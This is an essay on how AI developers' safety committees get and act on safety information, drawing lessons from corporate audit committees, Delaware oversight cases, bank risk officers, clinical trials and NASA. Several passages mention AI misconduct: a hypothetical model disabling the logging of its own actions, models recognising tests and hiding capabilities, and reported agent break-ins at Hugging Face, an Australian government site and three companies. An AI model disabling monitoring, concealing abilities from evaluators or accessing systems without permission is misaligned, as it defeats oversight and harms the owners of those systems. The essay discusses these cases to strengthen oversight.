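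The test on complaints is also unresolved. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires large developers to give employees an anonymous way to report dangers and to share the reports with directors. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, and the following week they addressed an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the SSC, the Safety Advisory Group and another advisory body. They denied being the source of a leak and warned that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. The letter does not prove that the private channels had failed, since the three may have wanted publicity. But if their former colleagues are afraid to speak, an anonymous channel to the committee would be especially useful, because employees could use it without having to trust their managers.

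### Do independent directors make a difference?

Some evidence links a higher share of outside directors to less accounting fraud. Beasley (1996), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Relation Between the Board of Director Composition and Financial Statement Fraud*, compared 75 companies that had published fraudulent accounts with 75 similar companies that had not. Outside directors held about 50% of board seats at the fraudulent companies and about 65% at the others. Having an audit committee was not significantly associated with fraud. The comparison cannot show that outsiders prevented fraud, since executives who intend to cheat may choose boards with fewer outsiders.

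In *Audit Committee, Board of Director Characteristics, and Earnings Management*, Klein (2002) studied earnings management, which is more common than fraud. Reported profits depend partly on estimates, such as how many customers will fail to pay, and executives can use these estimates to make a year look better. Klein measured how far the estimates departed from what each company's business would predict, using 692 annual observations of large American companies from 1991 to 1993. The departures were smaller where audit committees were more independent, and grew when committees became less independent.

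The effect was strongest where outsiders were in the minority. Klein found no clear further benefit from moving from a majority of independent directors to a fully independent committee, although the law soon required one. If safety committees work the same way, OpenAI's original committee, with three outsiders among nine members, was in the range where independence matters most. A single executive among five members might do much less harm. But Klein measured ordinary distortions across many companies, and a rule against any executives may be worth having for the rare case in which one determined executive persuades the other members.

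Pomeroy and Thornton (2008) conducted a meta-analysis of 27 studies of audit committee independence and found that the results depended heavily on what researchers had measured. Independence was more clearly linked to the quality of the outside audit than to the estimates in the accounts. This fits how the committee works, since it controls the auditor directly but sees the estimates only after others have made them.

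Independent boards do not seem to make companies more profitable. Bhagat and Black (2002), in *The Non-Correlation Between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance*, studied more than 900 large American companies. Companies with poor profits tended to add independent directors, but companies with more independent boards did no better in the long run. The study did not find that independence did lasting damage either. These results count against the claim that independence improves management in general. They are weaker evidence against independent safety committees, which exist partly to prevent harm that never appears in a company's profits.

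Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010) helped explain these mixed results in *When Are Outside Directors Effective?* Companies usually choose their own boards, which makes it hard to separate the effect of outsiders from the reasons for appointing them. The new audit committee rules forced some companies to add outsiders while others already complied, so the researchers could compare the two groups. They judged how hard it was for outsiders to learn about a company partly by how many financial analysts followed it and how much those analysts' forecasts differed. Adding outsiders improved performance at companies that were easy to learn about but worsened it at companies that were hard to learn about.

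These measures might understate how hard a famous AI developer is for outsiders to understand, because they count the analysts who follow it, and analysts forecast revenue. Learning whether a model can help with a cyberattack is much harder. The tests are new, many results are secret, and the people who can interpret them mostly work for the developer. The study therefore suggests that adding outsiders who know little about AI could make a safety committee worse. A company can address this without bringing the chief executive back, by appointing specialists, as OpenAI has done, or by giving the committee its own analysts.

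Formal tests of independence also miss social ties. In *It Pays to Have Friends*, Hwang and Kim (2009) looked for ties between directors and chief executives at the 100 largest American companies, such as a shared university or home region. By the usual tests, 87% of the boards were independent, but the figure fell to 62% when the researchers also counted directors with social ties to the chief executive as not independent. Chief executives whose boards passed both tests received lower pay, and their pay and their jobs depended more on performance. AI safety researchers often share former employers, funders and co-authors, so a committee of them might do considerably worse on a similar test.

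### Where the comparison with accounting breaks down

An auditor compares a company's accounts with standards that the company did not write. Auditors need a licence, and a public board created by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act inspects the firms that audit listed companies. An audit committee can therefore ask whether the accounts follow the rules, and expect another qualified auditor to give roughly the same answer as the company's own. Accounting still involves judgement, as the experiment on former Andersen auditors showed, but auditors who disagree are applying the same settled rules.

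A safety committee often has no such rules to apply. OpenAI judged GPT-6 Astra's safeguards sufficient with a refusal rate of 91.5%, but no accepted standard sets the pass mark at 90%, 99.9% or any other figure, or specifies which attempts the test should include. Since OpenAI also writes its own thresholds, even a fully independent committee could confirm that the company had followed its procedure without learning whether the model was safe. Safety committee members must therefore use more judgement than audit committee members, so their expertise and loyalties matter more.

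A listed company can choose its audit committee from thousands of retired finance directors and accountants who have never worked for it. Far fewer people can assess a frontier model, and many of them have worked for a developer, taken its research money or founded a company that serves the industry. Kolter, for example, co-founded Gray Swan AI, which tests AI models for weaknesses and whose likely customers are developers. METR, one of OpenAI's outside assessors, grew out of Christiano's Alignment Research Center. Neither connection shows that anyone's judgement is compromised, but a rule that excluded everyone with such ties might leave a committee with few members who understood the evidence.

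Time away from the industry can also leave members with outdated knowledge. An accountant who retired three years ago still knows most of what an audit committee needs, but a researcher who left a developer that long ago may never have worked with the kinds of agents a safety committee now has to judge. A safety committee could reasonably accept shorter gaps since a member's last job at a developer, while keeping the audit committee's ban on current executives and consulting fees and publishing every remaining tie.

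The audit rules on resources need much less adjustment. A committee can choose its own examiner, set its own budget and hear from employees in private even without settled standards. Those powers may matter more in AI safety than in accounting, because directors without an agreed standard have to do more of the investigating themselves.

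## How safety information reaches directors

A safety committee can have independent members, a budget and the power to halt a release, and still approve a dangerous model because nobody told it about the danger. The members of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) learn about a new model mostly from briefings by the company's leaders. Schuett points out that executives may tell part-time directors what they think the board wants to hear. Directors can also miss much of the relevant information even when nobody intends to mislead them.

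### Losing a warning on the way up

Suppose a tester gives a new model 1,000 office tasks and finds that in six of them it switched off the software that records its actions. Her team leader puts this on page 40 of a report, under the heading "99.4% of runs without incident". The memo for the executives mentions "isolated logging issues", and the directors see a slide with a green box next to the word "monitoring". Nobody has lied, but the directors don't know about the six runs, so they can't ask about them.

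This warning was lost in a summary, but others are lost because someone has to choose which tests to run, which version of the model to test, and which results to report. Schuett notes that the people who develop a model often run the tests during its training, and that they may play down a worrying result without realising it. Even a full and accurate report can be useless if it arrives the night before a launch or a week after it. Sometimes a person leaves out a problem, either to hide it or because they believe a colleague has already fixed it.

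These losses add up. If a warning has to pass through four people, and each passes it on intact 90% of the time, it reaches the board only 66% of the time (0.9⁴), so directors miss about a third of warnings even though everyone in the chain is fairly conscientious. If all four people halved their error rate, directors would still miss 19%. Keeping the original chain and adding a separate route that carried only half of all warnings would cut the loss slightly further, to 17%. The separate route would have to start from the test results, because someone who relied on the executives' memo would miss the same warnings.

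### What Delaware law requires

Anthropic and OpenAI Group are Delaware companies, and Delaware's courts have long held that directors must try to keep themselves informed. The duty is named after Caremark, a health care company that paid about $250 million in fines and repayments after an investigation into its payments to doctors who referred patients to it. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to prevent this. In 1996, Chancellor William Allen approved a settlement and wrote that directors must make a good-faith effort to ensure that the company has a system for reporting such problems to them.

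Caremark's board did not clearly lack such a system, since the company had compliance policies and internal auditors. Allen thought the shareholders would probably have lost at trial. He wrote that only "a sustained or systematic failure of the board to exercise oversight" would show bad faith. The settlement created a compliance committee of four directors, only two of whom had to come from outside management.

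Shareholders seldom made much progress with such claims before the Delaware Supreme Court decided *Marchand v. Barnhill* in 2019. The case concerned Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker that had to recall all its products, shut every plant and lay off over a third of its workers after a listeria outbreak in 2015. The outbreak caused three deaths, according to *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill* (Atkins and Lockwood, 2019).

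Blue Bell's managers had received test results showing listeria in the plants, but the board's minutes contained no sign that the managers had told the directors. The board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss food safety, and no rule on what managers had to report. The directors did hear some good news about safety, which may have reassured them.

Blue Bell argued that it followed food regulations and that managers kept the board informed about operations. The court replied that "nominal compliance" did not show that the board had its own system for monitoring food safety, as Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) explains. The court reversed a lower court's dismissal and let the shareholders' case proceed, but it did not decide whether their allegations were true. An AI developer that publishes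 test reports and follows its safety framework could be in a similar position if its directors had no regular way to learn what the tests found.

The next important case arose from two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. Boeing's board also had no committee responsible for safety. Its audit committee dealt mainly with financial risk, managers reported on safety when they chose to, and employees' safety complaints had no established route to the directors. The board's first conference call about the 2018 crash was optional for directors. In 2021, Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn ruled that shareholders could sue the directors both for failing to set up a reporting system and for ignoring the warning from the first crash.

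### Boeing after it built a reporting system

Boeing settled the case for $237.5 million and agreed to changes like those many people want from AI developers. It created an Aerospace Safety Committee of independent directors, required at least three directors to have relevant expertise, and separated the jobs of chief executive and chair. A new safety organisation reported to both the chief engineer and the committee.

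According to *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026), Boeing's safety committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. It received reports on recent incidents, repairs to defective parts, the risks Boeing was tracking, and Speak Up, an internal programme that let employees report safety problems confidentially. Boeing aimed to tell the directors about serious incidents within 24 hours, or as soon as practicable. The full board discussed safety at every meeting.

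During much of this period, an expert panel appointed by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, was examining Boeing's safety culture. After reading thousands of pages of documents and interviewing more than 250 people, the panel reported in February 2024 a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees on safety. Many employees did not understand their role in the company's safety system, and some were unsure which reporting channel to use or doubted that the channels would protect them. Boeing had changed the management of the employees who check aircraft for the FAA, but the panel thought they could still face retaliation.

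In December 2023, two months before the FAA's panel reported, the Aerospace Safety Committee learned that employees were making fewer Speak Up reports than in the previous year. A fall in reports may mean that there are fewer problems or that people are afraid to mention them. To find out which, a director would have to talk to employees, as the panel did, or send someone independent to do so.

The following month, a panel called a door plug blew off a 737 MAX in flight and left a hole in its side. Investigators found that four bolts were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed them to repair some rivets and had not put them back. They also did not record the removal or have anyone inspect the door plug afterwards. Seven passengers and a crew member suffered minor injuries.

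Shareholders sued again, and in August 2026 Zurn, by then a justice of the Delaware Supreme Court, dismissed the case. The shareholders had filled 95 pages with warnings from reports to the board and its committees, but Zurn thought most were routine updates on general risks, often with management's plans for dealing with them. Directors are liable only if they act in bad faith, and Zurn considered these warnings "yellow flags". She dismissed the claims with prejudice, so the shareholders cannot bring them again, as noted by Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley, whose law firm represented the directors.

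Part of the case shows how a summary can hide a problem. Boeing's compliance reports for 2022 and 2023 told directors that the FAA had sent the company formal notices. In a later plea agreement, Boeing acknowledged that the regulator had acted numerous times since 2019 over its policy on removing parts. An undocumented removal led to the door plug accident. But the shareholders had not shown that the board knew what the notices were about, so Zurn held that the notices could not count as a warning the directors had ignored. If the notices did concern removals, the directors knew that the regulator had complained but not that its complaints were about the kind of work that led to the accident.

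Boeing's directors also heard repeatedly that workers were incorrectly certifying manufacturing steps as complete. According to the 2023 report, the problem had remained steady since 2021 and attempts to fix it had not yet produced "meaningful improvement". Zurn accepted that managers were still working on it, which was enough to protect the directors from liability. A safety committee should do more than avoid liability, and when a problem has continued for three years, directors could reasonably ask someone other than the responsible managers to investigate.

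Delaware law gives AI developers' boards a good reason to set up a reporting system, but little reason to find out whether it works. It also distinguishes breaking the law from taking a business risk, and gives directors much more freedom over the second. Releasing a model that could help hackers may be dangerous but legal. Even when shareholders win a lawsuit, they recover the company's losses, so harm to the public counts only as far as it costs the company money.

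### A risk officer with two bosses

Banks deal with the same problem by having a senior executive report directly to the board. Under the Federal Reserve's rules, large American banks must have a board risk committee and a chief risk officer, who measures and challenges the risks that the business units take. The officer reports directly to both the committee and the chief executive, and the committee must review the officer's reports at least once a quarter. The bank must also set the officer's pay so that it doesn't discourage an objective assessment.

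The chair of a bank's risk committee must be independent and not have worked for the bank in the previous three years. At least one member must have experience of managing risk at a large, complex company. But the rules do not require every member to be independent, so a bank's chief executive could sit on its risk committee, though not on its audit committee. Banking regulators apparently cared more about who runs the risk committee and who reports to it than about excluding every executive from it.

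Suppose that an AI developer had such an officer, and the chief executive wanted to describe a model's safeguards as adequate. If the risk officer disagreed, she could tell the committee openly and without permission, because reporting to it would be part of her job. Knowing this, the chief executive might settle more disagreements before the meeting. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, by contrast, approves releases with the chief executive, and so is in a weaker position to give the board an independent view of them.

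*Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) examines whether banks' performance in the crisis of 2007 and 2008 was related to their governance, including whom their chief risk officers reported to. It covers 372 American banks but has data on chief risk officers for only a much smaller group. Banks whose risk officers reported directly to the board had significantly better stock returns and returns on equity than those whose officers reported to the chief executive or someone else. The usual measures of good governance, including the proportion of independent directors, mostly had either no clear relationship with performance or a negative one.

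This supports the view that where directors get their information matters more than whether they are formally independent. It fits Duchin and colleagues' finding that outside directors help most when information is easy to obtain. But few banks used this reporting line at the time, and those that did may have been more cautious in other ways. The study also measured shareholders' losses, not the harm failing banks did to everyone else.

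Ellul and Yerramilli came closer to measuring danger in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013). They scored 72 American bank holding companies annually from 1995 to 2010 on the strength and independence of their risk management. The score depended partly on whether the chief risk officer was a senior executive, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was. Their main measure of danger was how much a bank's shares lost on the worst 5% of trading days.

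Banks with higher scores had smaller losses on those days in the following year and earned more on their assets. Those with higher scores before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans and performed better during it. These differences may arise because cautious banks are more likely to hire powerful risk officers. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to account for this possibility but couldn't completely rule it out. Still, their results suggest that a risk officer's status and reporting line both matter. A senior officer whom the chief executive cannot easily ignore may be more useful to the board than a junior one with a right to address it.

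The rules did not prevent Silicon Valley Bank's failure in March 2023. The bank had no chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022, and the Federal Reserve's review found that directors had not received adequate information from managers. When the bank's own model showed that it was taking too much interest-rate risk, managers changed the model's assumptions, which made the risk look smaller. A committee that saw only the new figure would have thought the problem was getting better. AI developers choose their own tests and thresholds, so directors need to hear about changes to a test as well as its results.

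### Who checks what the board is told

A chief risk officer gives directors an estimate of how large a risk is, and the head of internal audit tells them how far they can trust it, for example by reporting that the method behind it is flawed. Schuett argues that AI developers need internal auditors because test results can mislead directors. A developer may not test for a particular danger, or a model may behave differently in real use than it did in testing. A model may also learn to recognise a test and hide what it can do. Auditors could examine how the company chose its tests and sit in on the meetings where staff interpret the results.

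Auditors could also check whether a company follows its own safety framework. Pausing a model's development is very expensive, so everyone involved has a reason to conclude that the safeguards are good enough. Schuett suggests that auditors attend meetings, interview staff and read internal documents to find out whether staff apply the framework seriously or only complete its steps. For example, auditors could take ten serious results from the last round of testing and check whether, and when, each one appeared in the board's papers. If only six appeared, two of them after the launch, directors would learn that their briefings were incomplete and sometimes late, which executives would be unlikely to tell them.

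The auditors' independence is hard to maintain. Schuett warns that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who formally report to the board. A manager can discourage an investigation without ordering the auditor to drop it, for example by answering questions slowly or by reminding her that the launch is on Friday and that she may want a job in his department next year. For this reason, Schuett also recommends outside reviewers. He accepts that audits will delay some releases and that few people understand both auditing and AI.

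Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, set out the practical choices this proposal involves. Auditors can examine the models themselves, surrounding systems such as monitoring and security, or how people make decisions. Checking models gives the most direct evidence about danger but requires scarce experts, and the results soon go out of date. Checking decision-making is cheaper and the findings last longer, but a company can have excellent procedures and poor security. Gomez and colleagues cite Equifax, a credit-reporting company that had written policies for handling security incidents but failed to fix a known flaw before hackers used it in 2017.

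They favour having a head of audit inside the company who can bring in outside specialists. The company then does not have to send its most sensitive material to an outside firm, and the specialists make the findings more credible. Employees who move into audit from a safety team should wait before they review work they helped to design. How much the auditors can tell the board also depends on what the company lets them see:

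| What auditors can see | What they can tell directors |
|---|---|
| Organisation charts, policies and board minutes | Who is supposed to make each decision |
| Test methods and descriptions of safeguards | Whether the procedures would work if staff followed them |
| Interviews and records of incidents | Whether staff follow the procedures in practice |
| Raw test results, system logs and the models themselves | Whether the reported results are correct |

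The most useful evidence is also the most dangerous to share, because someone could use it to steal a model or get round its safeguards. To reduce this risk, Gomez and colleagues suggest supervised rooms, time limits and different levels of access. If a company still refuses access to something important, the auditors should tell the board that they can offer only limited assurance. Directors who know what the auditors couldn't check can then ask the chief executive why.

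Keeping audits up to date is a harder problem, because major AI models come out roughly every 110 days, according to an estimate cited by Gomez and colleagues. Companies in most industries audit their riskiest activities about once a year. At that rate, an auditor who checked the safeguards in January could be three models behind by December. A rapid review takes six to eight weeks, about half the time between releases, and provides less certainty. It would make sense to audit decision-making once a year, use automated checks for security and monitoring, and reserve rapid reviews for incidents or sudden jumps in a model's abilities.

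AI developers' scores in Stelling and colleagues' comparison showed that they have been slow to adopt this idea. A company that sells shares to the public may have to create an audit department, but auditors traditionally concentrate on money. A department that checks only the accounts would not give the safety committee another source of safety information.

### When staff go directly to the board

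Employees can also get safety concerns to directors without going through their managers. Schuett suggests that they take these concerns to internal auditors, who don't answer to the managers under suspicion but can still protect confidential information. For example, an engineer who thinks a model is dangerous, and whose boss has threatened to fire him, could tell an auditor, who would then tell the directors. The engineer would not need to go to the press or get a director's attention himself.

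Former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's experience illustrates why a formal route is useful. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024 that he had written a memo criticising the company's security and shared it with some of its directors. He said OpenAI gave him a warning for doing so and later cited the memo as a reason for dismissing him. OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to his dismissal and disputed his account of its security. It also told *The New York Times* that it had already informed the board about an earlier security incident he had discussed.

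Outsiders can't settle this dispute, but it may have led other employees to believe that contacting a director can get them fired. If so, fewer will try, and the directors will see only that they receive few complaints. Under California's SB 53, directors must receive employees' anonymous reports at least quarterly. A company can finish testing a model and release it within a quarter, so a safety committee should receive urgent reports at once.

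Anonymous reports also have weaknesses, since they may be mistaken and investigators can't easily question whoever wrote them. A committee therefore needs people who can check a complaint without sending it back to the team it concerns. Boeing had confidential channels and a committee that received updates on them, but the FAA's panel still found that some employees did not trust the system. People are more likely to use a channel when they have seen a colleague's report lead to a change.

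### What OpenAI's former directors say they were not told

The best-known complaints about what an AI developer told its board come from OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. One of them, Helen Toner, said on the podcast *The TED AI Show* in May 2024 that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, and that Altman had not told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invested in other companies. She also said he had repeatedly given directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes, so they could not tell how well the processes were working.

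In late 2022, Altman told the directors that a safety board run jointly by OpenAI and Microsoft had approved three new features of GPT-4, Keach Hagey reported in *The Wall Street Journal* in 2025. Toner asked for the documents and found that the safety board had approved only one. Hagey also reported that Microsoft had tested an unreleased model in India without the safety board's approval, and that nobody had told the directors until an employee stopped one of them after a board meeting to ask whether she knew about the test.

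OpenAI rejected much of this criticism. Bret Taylor, its current board chair, said he was disappointed that Toner kept returning to these issues. He cited a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which concluded that a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety, led to the dismissal. In *The Economist*, Taylor and fellow director Larry Summers pointed out that ChatGPT used a model that had already been available for more than eight months.

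The reply about ChatGPT is reasonable, since an executive could honestly have seen it as a new way to use an old model rather than a major release. But the review's conclusion concerns why the directors dismissed Altman, not whether they had received accurate information, so Toner's account could be accurate even if a particular safety problem did not cause the dismissal. OpenAI has also published only a summary of the review. Schuett advises caution about reports of these events and says it is hard to know whether internal auditors would have made a difference.

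An auditor and an agreed list of events that executives must report would probably have helped with some of the specific disputes. The auditor could have checked the safety board's records and told the directors how many features it had approved. Toner found this out only because she doubted what she had heard and asked for proof, and part-time directors can't check every statement that way. The list, which would include any model test outside the company, would have removed the need to argue about whether ChatGPT or the test in India was important enough to report.

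### The warnings before the Hugging Face incident

*The New York Times* reported in September 2026 that security warnings from OpenAI staff went unheeded before the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.

A warning can go unheeded because it never reaches anyone with the power to act on it, in which case a better reporting channel might help. But executives may also have received the warnings and judged the risk acceptable, or agreed to fix the problem and not finished in time. The directors would then have needed to know what the executives decided, as well as the original warning. The SSC, which is overseeing OpenAI's investigation of the break-in, should therefore try to establish who received each warning, who decided how to respond, and whether anyone considered telling the committee.

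Warnings sometimes change decisions at OpenAI. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) reports that the company delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers raised safety concerns. Their concerns evidently reached people who could stop the release. But this happened after the Hugging Face incident, when executives had an especially strong reason to listen, and concerns about a launch get more attention than concerns about the security of an internal test.

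Developers have also been slow to report incidents to outsiders. ABC News reports that an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government health statistics website on 18 June, and that the country's prime minister complained that the company took too long to reveal it. Google did not disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May until *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it. Directors at either company may have learned of these events before the public did. But a developer could adopt the rule Boeing introduced after its crashes and tell its safety committee about any serious incident within 24 hours if possible. It could apply the same deadline when an executive decides not to act on a serious warning from staff.

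## The power to stop: clinical trials, spaceflight and nuclear plants

Directors who learn of a danger in time need a way to delay the work, often against colleagues who have promised a date to customers or investors. Reviewers of clinical trials can usually only recommend that a drug company stop a trial, but the company may find it almost impossible to refuse. NASA told investigators that any employee could stop an operation, yet nobody stopped the events that destroyed the space shuttle Columbia. A regulator can shut nuclear plants, and an organisation the industry set up also gives their operators' chief executives blunt criticism.

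### Clinical trials: reviewers who see the results first

A drug company usually tests a new medicine by dividing patients at random into a group that takes it and a group that does not. In many large trials, a data monitoring committee of outside experts compares the two groups during the trial, then recommends that the company continue, change or stop it. Advisers to the US National Heart Institute first proposed such committees in 1967 because people who run a trial cannot be fully objective about its early results.

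The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new drugs, describes current practice in its draft guidance, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024). The draft will eventually replace a 2006 version, but it had not taken effect when Advarra, a research services company, published *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document*. Neither version of the guidance is binding, and US rules require a data monitoring committee only for certain emergency research on patients who cannot give consent.

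The company running the trial generally chooses the committee's members, sometimes through a steering committee, and pays them. That looks like a serious weakness. As safeguards, members should have no other continuing financial relationship with the company or its direct competitors, and no other role in the trial. FDA also advises companies not to appoint people with strong known views on the treatment. A similar rule at an AI developer might exclude some of the best-informed safety researchers, especially if it covered views about AI in general and not only about the model under review.

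The committee's main advantage is that only its members and the statisticians who prepare its reports should see how the two groups compare. Company staff can attend an open session to discuss matters such as recruitment and missing data, but they leave before the committee discusses the comparison. A written charter sets out what the committee will examine and what it may recommend, and members should accept it before anyone analyses early results. Committees usually require less evidence to stop a trial for harm than to stop it because the drug works.

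Pfizer's trial of torcetrapib, a drug that raised "good" cholesterol, is a well-documented case of a company stopping a trial on its monitors' advice. Pfizer had spent nearly $1 billion on the drug. *End of Drug Trial Is a Big Loss for Pfizer* (Berenson, 2006) reported that on Thursday 30 November 2006 the chief executive, Jeffrey Kindler, said publicly that torcetrapib could be among the most important developments in heart disease for decades. On Friday evening, the monitors recommended stopping the trial because they had counted 82 deaths among patients taking torcetrapib with an existing drug, and 51 among those taking the existing drug alone. Pfizer's senior executives were on a conference call by 8 the next morning and decided within three hours to stop the trial. By that night they had abandoned the drug. The company's shares then fell 11%, a loss of $21 billion in market value, according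 to The New York Sun's *Pfizer Shares Fall 11% on Failure Of Cholesterol Drug*.

Of the trial's 15,067 patients, about 1.1% of those taking torcetrapib had died, compared with 0.7% of the others. A doctor could not have noticed that difference among their own patients. One London centre had 148 patients in the trial and none of them died (Medical Xpress, *Major paper informs debate on use of good cholesterol raising drugs*, 2007). *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (Barter, Caulfield and colleagues, 2007) estimated that torcetrapib raised the risk of death by 58% (95% confidence interval 14% to 119%). Regular checks also mattered, because only a month earlier the committee had told Pfizer that it saw no reason to stop the trial.

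### Why Pfizer could hardly refuse

FDA makes clear that the company makes the final decision on a committee's recommendation. But nobody at Pfizer had seen the comparison before 2 December, so its executives had no evidence of their own to dispute the advice. If they had rejected it, they would have needed doctors at about 100 hospitals and clinics to keep giving patients a drug that independent experts had just linked to extra deaths.

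Pfizer also needed the FDA's approval to sell torcetrapib, so it had little to gain from finishing a trial that would probably show the drug to be harmful. A company must investigate whether it has to report safety findings like these to the FDA, which can ask for the committee's records after the trial.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) also gives advice that an executive may reject, but it has none of these advantages. The chief executive can see the same test results, OpenAI does not need a regulator to accept the group's conclusion, and the public may never learn what the group recommended. How easily an executive can reject advice depends on who holds the evidence and who will find out about the rejection, so an advisory committee can be strong in one industry and weak in another.

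An AI developer could not fully copy the secrecy of a clinical trial, because its engineers need test results to improve a model. But it could ask outside testers to run a final set of tests and send the results only to the safety committee until the committee had reached a view. The committee and the company could agree beforehand which results would justify a delay, so that nobody could set the criteria after seeing the results. The chief executive, like Kindler, would then receive the recommendation and act on it but have no part in producing it.

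As with AI safety committees, a very strict definition of independence can exclude the most knowledgeable people. The FDA therefore recommends limited contact between the company and the committee, with clear rules on which sessions company staff may attend and which data they may see.

### Columbia and the safety staff who depended on the shuttle programme

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had struck its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concluded that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam.

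NASA had told the Board that any employee could stop an operation "at the mere glimmer of a problem". The headquarters safety office also had to sign a certificate before each flight. The Board found that these powers meant little in practice. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the wing and managers refused. The engineers then had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without those pictures. Their briefing on the damage took 40 minutes at one meeting, but only three minutes at the meeting of senior managers. Safety staff attended these meetings but were largely silent.

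One reason was that the shuttle programme paid for most of its own safety work, and its budget affected how much of that work it could "buy". One official held four overlapping safety roles in the programme, at a space centre and for headquarters, and so had to give an independent assessment of his own activities. Safety staff also lacked the resources to do their own detailed analysis, so they had to argue with people who nearly always knew more.

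NASA had been told much of this before. The commission that investigated the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986 recommended an independent safety office with direct authority. NASA created an office but did not give it that authority. In 1990, congressional auditors found that safety offices at the space centres got most of their money from the activities they were checking. NASA had still not centralised the funding when Columbia launched on its final flight. A 2002 task force proposed giving an independent safety group one of "three keys" needed to certify a flight, with NASA and its main contractor holding the other two.

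The shuttle programme could also excuse itself from its own requirements. It listed 4,222 components whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew, and it had granted waivers for 3,233 of them. A waiver let the shuttle fly with a part that engineers could not redesign or replace. More than a third of these waivers had not been reviewed for ten years. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte said, in a report by Warwick for FlightGlobal.

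The Columbia Accident Investigation Board therefore proposed an independent technical authority that would set the requirements, decide what counted as an anomaly, verify that each shuttle was ready and be the only body able to grant waivers. NASA headquarters would pay for it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

If only the reviewer can grant waivers, the people who want to launch have to ask for one, whereas a reviewer who can only object has to notice a problem and speak up before the launch. OpenAI's rule that the chief executive may accept any remaining risk is close to letting the shuttle programme grant its own waivers.

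The Board also had some evidence that independent checks reduce failures. The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit research centre, verifies rockets for the US Air Force and is free of pressure over cost and schedule. The Air Force's launches failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. The Board credited the corporation's work for the lower rate, but the two sets of launches may also have differed in their rockets and budgets.

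### What NASA built, and how well it worked

NASA made its chief engineer the technical authority, and the chief engineer gave "warrants" to senior engineers for particular systems, such as the shuttle's engines, or technical fields. These engineers decided on exceptions to technical requirements. They did not report to programme managers, and a separate headquarters fund paid for their work. NASA also set up an Engineering and Safety Center, which it described in its 2004 return-to-flight plan as a source of independent testing, analysis and review.

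This arrangement lasted only until early 2006, when a new administrator, Michael Griffin, began moving technical authority into the existing engineering departments at NASA's space centres. Engineers there still did not answer to programme managers, because the two chains of command met only at the administrator. Before a flight, the technical authority certified that the requirements were strict enough, the programme manager certified that the shuttle met them, and the safety staff certified that the manager had complied. The change gave authority to people who knew the work better but were closer to the projects they had to judge.

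In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its chief safety officer both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery until engineers had fixed a remaining problem with the foam. Griffin decided to launch, explaining publicly that if foam damaged the shuttle, the astronauts could wait on the space station for rescue, so he was risking the vehicle and not the crew. The two officials accepted his decision, and Discovery returned safely. The outcome doesn't prove that Griffin was right, but unlike Columbia's managers, he had heard the objections and answered them openly. The new authority still did not hold a "third key", because the head of the agency could overrule it.

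An outside panel that checked NASA's preparations for returning to flight gave it mostly high marks in 2005, but some members added an appendix complaining of "smugness substituting for knowledge" (Kestenbaum, 2005, *Report Questions Some NASA Procedures*). In remarks from the review published by SpaceRef, reviewers praised the workforce but blamed NASA's leaders for making the return slower and more expensive than necessary. These criticisms came before Griffin's changes and were mainly about leadership, which a new reporting line may not improve.

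The shuttle flew 22 more times before it retired in 2011, and no more crews died. This is weaker evidence of improved safety than it seems, because NASA had lost two shuttles in its first 113 flights. At that rate, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would have been (111/113)²², or about 68%.

NASA still had separate technical authorities in 2024, when Boeing's Starliner capsule lost the ability to manoeuvre properly as it carried two astronauts to the space station. NASA eventually brought the capsule back empty. Investigators found "overly risk-tolerant" leadership, and NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said that more than 30 launch attempts had produced "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue", according to Michigan Public (2026). NASA classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, although nobody was hurt. Separate authority for engineers evidently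 did not protect the agency from pressure on its leaders.

### Nuclear reviewers and the pressure of cost and schedule

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought NASA should learn from the US Navy, whose nuclear-powered ships had accumulated more than 5,500 years of reactor operation without a reactor accident. The people who set the Navy's technical requirements do not manage cost or schedule. The director of the reactor programme serves for at least eight years, long enough to outlast many of the people who might want a quick decision. Programme leaders ask for dissenting opinions, and when nobody offers one, managers have to examine the proposal critically themselves.

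The Navy programme that designs and tests reactors is also responsible for their safety, and the fleet operates them within limits that the programme sets. This supports the case for keeping expert insiders involved in safety, provided their careers do not depend on a ship sailing on time. In SUBSAFE, a related programme for submarines, a manager who wants an exception to a requirement needs consent from both the body responsible for that requirement and a separate body that checks compliance.

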